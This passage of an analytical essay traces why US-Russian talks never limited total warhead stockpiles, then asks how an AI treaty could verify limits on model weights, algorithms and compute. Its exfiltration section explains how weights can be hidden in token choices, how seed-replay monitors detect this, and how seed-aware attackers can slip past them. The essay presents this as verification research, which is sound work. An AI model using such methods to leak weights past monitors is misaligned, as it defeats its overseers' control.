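- a legal agreement that would let the two countries share secret information

None of this would have limited how many warheads either country could have. The main aim was to keep material from old warheads out of new ones, though the same information could have been used for a later limit.

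The technical work went fairly well. In November 1994, American and Russian experts met at the Livermore laboratory and used a narrow band of gamma-ray energies to identify the grade of plutonium in a container and estimate its minimum mass. But they never agreed on which measurements inspectors should make.

The exchange of figures went worse. In September 1994 the American and Russian presidents promised to exchange data on their total stockpiles, and in January 1995 the United States proposed a list of what each side would declare. Russia rejected it, apparently because it asked for too much detail, according to *Conclusions from the Russian-U.S. Workshop on Warhead Transparency*, the record of a 1998 meeting published by an arms control center at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. American law also barred the United States from sharing classified data without a formal agreement,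 and talks on that agreement stalled. The presidents announced further measures in May 1995, but the Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia had in effect suspended the talks. That autumn, after an internal review, the Russian government stopped them altogether.

Bukharin and Luongo collected explanations from participants and observers. Russia was distracted by its coming presidential election, and its ministries coordinated badly. The nuclear ministry wasn't interested, and the security service resisted. Senior American officials didn't give the talks consistent attention. Only the security service's resistance clearly reflects the trade-off between transparency and security.

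American and Russian weapons laboratories kept working on the problem more quietly. Their first joint contract was worth about $400,000. By 1998 the American budget for the work was $10 million a year, and that summer the programme's leaders believed they could have a system ready within 12 months of a political decision.

The premise that the two countries couldn't verify a total limit was largely true, at least if inspectors had to confirm that each warhead was real. In a study cited by Los Alamos experts, testers defeated every unmonitored seal within five minutes. American laboratory experts called their analysis of radiation templates preliminary, and engineers still haven't found a way to make the equipment fully trustworthy.

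But the laboratories stopped because Russia's security services intervened, not because of a technical failure. The services interrupted the contracts in November 1998 and then slowed them down. Bukharin and Luongo trace this to a presidential summit in Helsinki the year before, which had drawn politicians' attention to a programme that few of them had noticed.

### The Helsinki framework and the two reserves

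At the Helsinki summit in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty. Under the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), each country would have 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures to make strategic warhead inventories transparent and to destroy some of the warheads. Experts would discuss tactical weapons and sea-launched cruise missiles as "separate issues".

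Even this ceiling applied only to deployed strategic warheads, according to the Acronym Institute, which published the American negotiating position. Still, it was a presidential commitment to go beyond counting launchers and reentry vehicles.

START III negotiations were due to begin once START II entered into force, which never happened. In 1994 the United States decided to keep enough warheads in reserve to roughly double its deployed force under START II. Bukharin and Luongo describe Russian worries about this reserve, known as the hedge, as a major obstacle to ratification in the Russian parliament. START III was supposed to ease those worries, but talks couldn't begin until Russia had ratified START II.

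The Russian parliament finally approved START II in 2000, but on the condition that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, stayed in force. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II. Negotiators therefore never had to settle how to verify an inventory of warheads.

Each government mainly wanted to limit the other's stored warheads. Russia wanted the United States to destroy its hedge, and the United States wanted Russia to cut its tactical weapons. At the 1998 workshop, some American participants suggested trading one for the other. The Russian participants replied that Russia would be interested in transparency for tactical weapons only if the United States withdrew its bombs from Europe and NATO made a binding promise not to put nuclear weapons in its new member countries. They were speaking unofficially, but the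 Russian government also opposed including tactical weapons in START III. The US government was reluctant to give up the hedge.

A limit on total warheads would also have restricted the United States' insurance against a crisis much more than Russia's. The United States had not produced plutonium cores on an industrial scale since 1989, and Los Alamos expected to be able to make only 20 a year by 2007, so the country relied on the warheads and cores it already had. Bukharin and Luongo thought Russia's factories could still produce thousands of warheads a year, which would have given Russia less need to store spares.

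Russia also had to keep making warheads because its warheads lasted only 10 to 15 years, compared with about 30 for American ones. With 4,000 warheads each, Russia would have to rebuild 270 to 400 a year and the United States about 130. Inspectors who saw 350 warheads leave a Russian factory couldn't easily tell whether all of them were replacements.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used this to argue against paying for Russian dismantlement. He expected Russia to "replace dismantled older warheads with newer models" at American expense. Bukharin and Luongo replied that secretly building strategic warheads would make little sense if Russia had already destroyed the missiles for them, and that Russia could hardly afford it. Their reply is weaker for tactical weapons, because Russia would still have the aircraft and launchers for conventional use.

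### The Moscow Treaty as a test

If verification was the main obstacle, two governments willing to do without it should have been able to limit stored warheads as easily as deployed ones. The Moscow Treaty (SORT) comes close to testing this because it added almost no verification of its own.

In November 2001 George W. Bush said the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. Vladimir Putin promised to respond in kind. According to the State Department's International Information Programs, the Russian general Yuri Baluyevskiy accepted the American numbers when officials met in January 2002, but he wanted a legally binding document and irreversible cuts. The Americans left open what form an agreement would take.

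Russia got its binding document, but the treaty let the United States store the warheads it removed from missiles, so the cuts were reversible. Any promise to destroy those warheads would have been hard to check, but so was much of what the two countries did promise. The more likely reason for leaving it out is that the United States wanted to keep its reserve.

The Moscow Treaty also disproves the premise that neither country would accept an unverified limit, at least as a general rule. The 1991–92 initiatives, which neither country could check, are further evidence against it. But the treaty was an easy case. The START I inspections were still running, and Woolf notes that the limit matched what the United States had already chosen in its 2001 review of nuclear forces, while Russia was cutting ageing weapons it couldn't afford to replace.

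The limit was also due to take effect only on the last day of 2012, the day the treaty would expire. New START replaced the treaty in 2011, so neither country ever had to meet the limit. This suggests that governments accept unverified limits when they don't expect the other side to gain much by cheating. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept an unverified limit on thousands of hidden warheads during a confrontation.

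### The Senate's condition on tactical weapons

When the US Senate debated New START in December 2010, one of the main objections was that the treaty did not limit Russia's tactical weapons. One supporter of the treaty, quoted in the Congressional Record (2010), cited an estimate that Russia had 5,390 of them and agreed that the disparity was a legitimate concern.

In the U.S. Senate, George LeMieux of Florida proposed amending the text of New START to require both countries to start talks on tactical weapons within a year. The change would have needed Russia's agreement and reopened the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010) argued for ratifying first and negotiating afterwards. It cited James Schlesinger, a former Republican defence secretary, who called ratification a necessary "precursor" to dealing with tactical weapons.

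The Senate rejected LeMieux's amendment but put a similar demand in its *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification*, whose conditions bound the American president but not Russia. One condition required Barack Obama to seek talks on tactical weapons within a year of the treaty taking effect. It also made it US policy to keep missile defence out of those talks, which ruled out one of the main things Russia wanted in return.

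In June 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic warheads by up to a third and invited Russia to join. Woolf records that Russian officials did not respond, and the talks never began. The two sides didn't get far enough to disagree about inspections, and they already knew how to count deployed strategic warheads.

### The warhead freeze offer of October 2020

Verification did matter in October 2020. New START was due to expire the following February, and the Trump administration would extend it only if Russia agreed to freeze its total number of warheads, including tactical ones. Putin offered a one-year extension without conditions, and the White House turned it down.

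On 20 October the Russian foreign ministry offered a one-year extension and a political commitment by both countries to freeze all their warheads for that year, on condition that the United States make no further demands. The State Department welcomed the offer and said it was ready to meet immediately to finalise a *verifiable* agreement. The two governments never settled that difference. Donald Trump lost the presidential election two weeks after the offer, and in February 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended New START for five years without a freeze.

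Both governments had publicly accepted, at least in principle, a cap on every warhead, but they disagreed about whether anyone would check it. This is the best evidence for the usual explanation that verification was the obstacle. The American concern was reasonable because neither side had declared a starting number for its whole arsenal, and the American estimate of Russia's tactical warheads was too broad to reveal a moderate increase.

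But the offer doesn't show that Russia wanted a lasting limit. Russia would have given up almost nothing in an unverified one-year freeze, and in return it would have kept New START's limits on American forces. The freeze would also have let the United States keep its hedge, which made it much easier for Washington to accept than a cut. With an election two weeks away, both governments also had reasons to look cooperative in public. They might have found a compromise on verification with more time, but they had already negotiated for six months without an agreement.

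### From the 2021 dialogue to the end of New START

In June 2021 Biden and Putin started a Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for the next treaty. The United States wanted that treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including tactical ones and the new long-range systems. Russia also wanted to discuss missile defence, weapons in space and long-range conventional weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The two sides met three times but had not agreed on what a treaty should cover when Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

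The invasion also affected inspections under New START, although both countries knew how to carry them out. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, citing American hostility. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was not complying with its obligations on inspections and meetings, and Russia suspended its participation the next month.

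Extending the treaty again would have required an amendment, which needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two countries worked on something new. Trump declined and let the treaty expire in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

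Putin's offer didn't include inspections, and the State Department thought Russia had probably exceeded the limit towards the end of 2025, so an American official could reasonably have doubted the offer's value. But the administration publicly said it refused because it wanted a broader treaty. By refusing, it gave up the limits without getting any better access to Russian forces.

### China, Britain and France

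China, which faces demands to join, has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so an equal ceiling for all three countries would be difficult to set at any level. A ceiling of 3,700 warheads, the size of the American stockpile, would allow China to increase its arsenal sixfold. A ceiling of 620, the size of the Chinese stockpile, would require the United States to give up 83 per cent of its warheads and Russia 86 per cent. Unequal ceilings would require China to accept permanent inferiority.

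China has long said that the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, should cut first. It held one round of arms control talks with the United States, in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* argues that China won't negotiate until it has about as many weapons ready for use as the United States and Russia, which have roughly 1,780 each. The article cites a Pentagon assessment that China will reach that number in about 2035. If both the argument and the assessment are right, no inspection method would bring China into a treaty before then.

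Russia demands that British and French weapons count because those countries are American allies. Putin raised them when he suspended New START. Britain and France have been reluctant to join talks outside the existing meetings of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, mainly because their arsenals are much smaller.

Those five countries met in New York in October 2026. France, which chairs the group, had said in April that the agenda would include a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons. None of the governments has publicly described the results, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

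### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. Their joint declaration repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that the declaration contained no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations. According to The Korea Times, Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

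That morning, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, and he called this "a hard thing". If the cut came from the American stockpile, it would leave about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has. This is Trump's account of a private conversation, and China hasn't confirmed it. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts first. Either China's position has softened a little, or Xi chose not to press the condition at a friendly summit.

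Nothing more concrete has followed. On 26 November, the Russian news agency Bashinform reported that Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov had said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the leaders had discussed, but that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet. The Arms Control Association's magazine reported in its December issue that the United States was still not negotiating with either country.

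Proposals for what might follow New START return to counting launchers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to the treaty's old limit of 700 deployed intercontinental missiles and bombers. It cites Jeffrey Lewis's judgement that China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China might therefore accept the limit, but the limit would do little to slow its build-up. The paper also warns that the limit could become unstable without formal verification.

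### Comparing the explanations

Five explanations for the missing limit have some support in this history.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification was too hard | In 2020 the United States insisted on a verifiable freeze. In 1995 Russia's security service resisted the exchange of data. | The Moscow Treaty and the 1991–92 initiatives went ahead with little or no verification. Most later talks ended before anyone negotiated inspections. |
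| The United States wanted to keep its reserve | It kept the right to store warheads under START II and the Moscow Treaty. | It proposed a cap on all warheads in 2020, though at a level that preserved the reserve. |
| Russia depended on tactical weapons and wanted American bombs out of Europe | Russia kept these weapons out of START III and never began the talks that the Senate wanted. | Russia cut them deeply in the 1990s and offered to freeze them in 2020. |
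| Russia wanted limits on missile defence | Its parliament tied START II to the ABM Treaty, and Russia raised the subject again in 2021. | Russia signed the Moscow Treaty weeks before the United States left the ABM Treaty, and New START put no cap on interceptors. |
| The arsenals were unequal | China refuses to negotiate from a smaller arsenal, and equal limits on tactical weapons would fall almost entirely on Russia. | The total American and Russian stockpiles are fairly close in size. |

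The premise that both countries wanted a total limit has the least support of the three. The United States and Russia each wanted to limit the other's stored warheads. When the same agreement would have limited their own, they asked for concessions the other side wouldn't make, or they left the subject out. The 2020 freeze is a partial exception, but it wouldn't have required either country to destroy any warheads.

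The failed talks probably understate how much verification mattered. Governments rarely open talks on a limit they already know they can't verify, so the difficulty of verification may have kept many proposals from being made. START I's negotiators, for example, handled sea-launched cruise missiles through declarations partly because the missiles were so hard to count.

But the difficulty of verification can't explain the lack of progress on weapons that are easy to verify. Satellites can count silos, and New START's inspectors could count the warheads on missiles, yet Washington and Moscow have not agreed on new limits for those weapons since 2010. Enrichment plants are also large and hard to hide, yet China is producing much more enriched uranium than its civilian reactors need, according to the Hindustan Times. A halt to that production would be far easier to monitor than a warhead limit.

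Verification was therefore probably a real obstacle, but not the only one that could have prevented a treaty. If engineers had invented a perfect warhead detector in 1997, START III would still have depended on START II, and the two countries would still have disagreed about missile defence, the American hedge and the bombs in Europe. Even if they had settled all of those disputes, they would still have needed a way to check the numbers.

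### The cases against and for arms control

Critics of arms control argue that countries sign treaties when they have little to fear from each other, and that the treaties fail when relations turn bad. They can point to much of this history. Woolf's own account supports the claim about signing. The two countries limited missile defences after concluding that the technology was expensive and didn't work well. New START required few changes to American forces, and Russia was already below the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When relations collapsed in 2022, Russia refused to resume the inspections that the pandemic had halted, just when the United States had most reason to want them.

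The critics also argue that limits bind honest countries more tightly than countries willing to cheat. An American president who broke a treaty would face opposition from Congress, the courts and the press, whereas Russia deployed a missile that the United States and its allies concluded was banned under the INF Treaty. A two-country limit looks worse when a third country is expanding its arsenal. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the United States and Russia kept to 1,550 deployed warheads each, the United States could face about 2,550 Russian and Chinese warheads, though China might not deploy all of its warheads. Some American analysts already doubt that 1,550 is enough.

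Whether the combined number matters depends on what the weapons are for. To deter an attack, a country needs enough warheads left after a first strike to retaliate, which doesn't require matching every rival's total. Planners who want to be able to destroy both countries' missiles before launch need more warheads as those forces grow. Much of the American disagreement about numbers comes from this difference in strategy.

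Some critics also set a very high standard for verification. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the treaty banning nuclear tests "unverifiable". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that its monitoring system couldn't confirm that countries were carrying out no nuclear explosions of any size. He accused China of carrying out a test in 2020. American officials have put the alleged test's yield at 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. A monitoring system can fail that standard and still detect any test large enough to be of much military use. New START's defenders used the looser standard of finding militarily significant violations in time to respond.

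Defenders of arms control reply that it is worth writing down a cut both sides already want, because governments can change their minds. This is why Russia insisted on a legally binding Moscow Treaty. The 1991–92 initiatives were not legally binding, which made them easier to reverse.

They also note that each side learned about the other's forces through the treaties, which is why American estimates of Russia's strategic forces are much more precise than those of its tactical weapons. Without that knowledge, each side has more reason to plan for the worst.

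Contacts that began with arms control have also been useful in crises. When American forces went on alert on 11 September 2001, the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock, helped reassure the Kremlin that the United States was not preparing to attack Russia. The two countries still notify each other of missile launches even though New START has expired.

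Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to the missiles they have. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers. Checking the promise about warheads would require on-site inspections, so until those resumed it would be about as hard to verify as the freeze Russia offered in 2020.

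How the United States and Russia act without limits will help show who is right. If the treaties only recorded decisions both governments had already made, the two forces should stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for some time. If New START was holding them back, both countries should start loading stored warheads onto their missiles, as SIPRI expects Russia to do. But China's nuclear buildup gives the United States another reason to add warheads, so an American increase alone wouldn't prove that the treaty had been holding the country back.

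## Model weights and algorithms as items that cannot be counted

Most talks on warhead totals broke down before anyone had to work out how to count warheads in storage. An agreement to limit AI could face that problem much sooner, because it might limit a model's weights and the algorithms developers use to make the model, both of which are pure information.

An AI model is a very large mathematical formula, and its weights are the numbers in it. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through the formula and adjusting the weights until the results improve. They save the weights as a file, which anyone with suitable chips can load and run. Algorithms are the methods used to build and run the model, such as the structure of the formula, the procedure for adjusting the weights, and ways of getting better answers from a finished model.

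The table applies the six properties of a good proxy, all of which a missile silo has.

| Property | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from a distance | No | No |
| Large | No, a file of about a terabyte | No, a few pages of notes or code may be enough |
| Slow and costly to build | Only the first copy | Often slow to discover, but quick to pass on |
| Hard to disguise | No, an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file | No |
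| Needed to do the harm | Yes | Partly, since a developer with a worse algorithm can use more computing power |
| Countable without exposing secrets | Only for models that the owner declares | No, since describing an algorithm gives it away |

Secrecy is a bigger problem when inspecting model weights than when inspecting warheads, because an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, while one who learned a warhead's design would still have to build the warhead.

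### A terabyte that anyone can copy

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

The weights of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. One terabyte fits on a single portable drive, and copying it over a network connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes.

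Each copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so destroying copies proves very little. If inspectors watched Russia dismantle 50 warheads, they would know that Russia had 50 fewer than before, even if they didn't know how many were left. If they watched a company delete 50 copies of a model, the company could replace all 50 within hours from one hidden copy. Inspectors can't track materials instead, because copying a file doesn't use up a material like plutonium.

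Training also creates many copies of a model. Barnett points out that developers spread the model over many chips and save versions of it throughout. Even if the chips kept tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware while it runs, which would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider. He considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it.

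*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, follows this logic. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The draft doesn't try to recall these models and would ban only further training of them that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

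### What inspectors can check about a declared model

Inspectors can still check that a declared model hasn't changed, using the kind of cryptographic commitment that Perry and Zhukov proposed for warhead passports. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which a publisher gives the weights to a trusted registrar, who turns them into a short code and publishes the model's identifier. Anyone who receives an output can check a proof that it came from the registered weights.

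Two rival governments would have to trust the same registrar with the entire model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an alternative in which secure hardware computes the code when it loads the weights and signs a statement of which model it ran. The governments would then have to trust the hardware. Either way, the first code has to be right, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that it is.

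The next step is to show that a data centre runs the committed model. The method that takes the least computing is to run the model again on the same prompt. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one partly at random, using a number called the seed. A checker with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore get nearly the same text. Small rounding differences between chips cause occasional mismatches. *DiFR* (2025) allows for these by scoring how far each token departs from the expected one. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that this method could almost perfectly detect, after 300 tokens, a provider that had secretly switched to a compressed version of the model.

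However, the checker needs its own copy of the weights, which no government would give a rival. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by showing that the committed weights produced an output without revealing the weights, but they are slow to generate. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

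Proofs that need less computation check less of the model's calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* follows one random path back through the model and tests only the steps along it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 1 per cent for the operator and about 0.1 per cent for the checker, compared with 803 seconds for each zero-knowledge proof. These figures come from the method's designers. If they hold for the largest models, inspectors could check every output instead of a sample.

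None of these methods shows that a declared model is the only one. A company could prove that every answer to its customers came from the registered weights while running an undeclared model on other chips. *ZK-APEX* (2025), a method for proving that an operator has removed particular data from a model, addresses a similar problem by requiring every later output to refer to the new version's commitment. It does not cover the physical deletion of the old weights. A treaty could adopt the same rule and treat any output without a valid proof as a violation, but inspectors would need to know about all the chips that could produce such outputs.

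### Slowing the leak of weights from a site

Inspectors could also try to keep a model inside a particular site. A server that answers customers has to send data out, and an attacker who controls it can hide the weights in ordinary text. For example, where two words are equally plausible, choosing the first could stand for 0 and the second for 1. Rinberg and colleagues detect this by re-running the model with the same seed on a separate, trusted server and looking for tokens that the seed would not have produced.

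On a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited an undetected attacker to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Suppose a site sends out 1 terabyte of responses a day and the model is also 1 terabyte. Without checks, an attacker could steal the weights in about a day. With them, the attacker could take at most 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take at least 200 days, or at least 20 days if the site sent out ten times as much data.

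*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved the method by adding up weak evidence over many responses. On all four models tested, it quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. Attackers who knew the seed could confine their changes to near-ties, where honest chips also disagree, and on two of the models the method missed nearly all of these slower leaks. The researchers conclude that monitoring can limit this channel but not close it, because a server has to produce responses.

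Both studies are about theft, where the model's owner wants to catch the thief. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one cheating, and it could carry the weights out on a drive instead of hiding them in text. Inspectors would therefore have to control everything that left the building, starting before training began, because they couldn't account for copies made earlier.

### Algorithms as knowledge

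A researcher who changes jobs can take an algorithm along in memory, without copying a file. Secrecy has a poor record of preventing such leaks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even if companies protected them as well as Los Alamos protected the bomb.

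The closest proxy for algorithms is the researchers who know them, because people are easier to find than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could not tell how many of them to follow, because nobody knows in advance who could make the next important discovery.

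### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Algorithms matter to a treaty even if it doesn't mention them. When researchers find a more efficient way to train models, the same amount of computing produces a more capable one. A cap on training compute therefore becomes weaker each year, much as the SALT I cap on launchers did when both countries put more warheads on each missile.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single score for each of 179 models. They estimated how much extra computing raises the score by comparing models that Meta had trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing. Multiplying the computing by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) added 0.168 points. Among the leading models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year with no extra computing. A year of better methods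 therefore raised the score as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in two years (6 × 6). Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later, a legal run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed. After about two and a half years, it would produce one that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs have now passed roughly that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

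To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of that size in about three weeks. Inspectors who began by looking for large data centres would soon have to look for hardware that fits in a small room.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and other estimates range widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a lower one from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of better hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training for their level of ability.

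| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Computing for equal performance, from a 2024 study | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 36-fold |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Running open models | 3.2-fold (range 1.5 to 6.8) | 10-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training the leading models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 36-fold |
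| MIRI | Training the most efficient models | 16- to 60-fold | 256- to 3,600-fold |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score reasonable, but thought it overstated progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the improvement may come from better training data. That would make little difference to a treaty, because a cap on computing limits neither algorithms nor data.

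It matters more whether the gains would continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computing may explain most of the measured progress, since the savings from a new method depend heavily on the scale of training. If so, a cap on training would slow the gains in efficiency, and the cap would erode more slowly than any of these estimates suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that the savings are the same at every scale and say they lacked the data to test this. A treaty that let inspectors watch medium-sized training runs would give governments better evidence by showing how capable models of a fixed size became each year.

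### The MIRI draft's restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues don't think that lowering the cap would be enough. Even at a threefold gain each year, the slowest of the rates that they and Barnett consider, they expect that ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of progress at once. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, therefore restricts four kinds of research:

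- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across many scattered sites, or to get around the limits on computing
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to stop prohibited research in their territory and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. The body could move the boundaries as the technology changed.

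To detect breaches, the draft relies mainly on people:

- **Interviews.** American and Chinese officials would question researchers who had worked on restricted topics or worked on related ones.
- **Job records.** Inspectors would keep track of where these researchers worked.
- **Auditors.** The two countries would place staff inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.
- **Whistleblowers.** Governments would protect people who reported violations, offer them asylum and treat their non-disclosure agreements as void.
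- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors could visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, up to 20 times a year in each country.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods, so a new technique in one of these runs would also be some physical evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Challenge inspections look weaker than the rest. An executive council would have to approve them by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Both countries would still have their own intelligence agencies, and the draft gives them access to everything the international body learns.

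Interviews would work much better against large projects than small ones. Suppose inspectors interview 500 of the 5,000 leading researchers each year, chosen at random, and one in five interviews with members of a secret project exposes it. Each member then has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year. A project with 50 members would have about a 64 per cent chance of exposure (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and one with five members about 10 per cent. If none of the members were on the list of leading researchers, the chance would be zero, as it is for a warhead that a country never declared.

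Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They expect determined intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but say a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed.

### Freedom of inquiry

The obvious objection is that the draft would make it illegal to pursue, teach or publish certain ideas. The draft's closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. American courts never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech. In the best-known case, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case in 1979.

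The rule would also restrict far more ordinary work in AI. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to build a bomb, but companies and universities use machine learning for thousands of purposes. The exemption for specific applications helps, but it would be hard to decide what qualifies. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so a censor at the time could easily have classed it as a harmless application.

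Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's study of early attempts to control nuclear weapons, which found that secrecy can also harm deliberation within governments and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computing and algorithms, so limiting only one would let it keep improving through the other. Without research limits, they add, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be more intrusive. They accept that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but think a few people controlling a superintelligent system would be a greater danger to freedom.

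These replies are strong if continued progress carries something like a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects efficiency gains to slow under a cap on computing, could reasonably support the cap but reject the limits on research.

### Whether the restrictions could work

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, lists several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that won't admit inspectors to its military data centres probably won't open its classified research programmes either, so other governments couldn't confirm that it had no secret AI project. But he notes that few people can advance the most capable models, so rivals might notice if a government recruited several of them and they stopped appearing in public.

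That advantage depends on people doing the research. If AI systems could do most of it, a secret project would need few scientists, and inspectors would learn little from interviews and job records. They would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

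## Inference compute and the limits of counting chips

Chips are the part of AI most like a missile silo. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, only a few factories can make them, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, therefore bases its whole verification scheme on accounting for computing power. The paper rejects tracking electricity because it has too many other uses, and algorithms because they take up too little space to track.

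The table applies the six properties of a good proxy to a large data centre and to the chips inside it.

| Property | Large data centre | Single AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from a distance | Usually | No |
| Large | Yes | No |
| Slow and costly to build | Yes | Yes, about $30,000 each, from very few factories |
| Hard to disguise | Partly, since an owner could build underground or split it into small sites | No |
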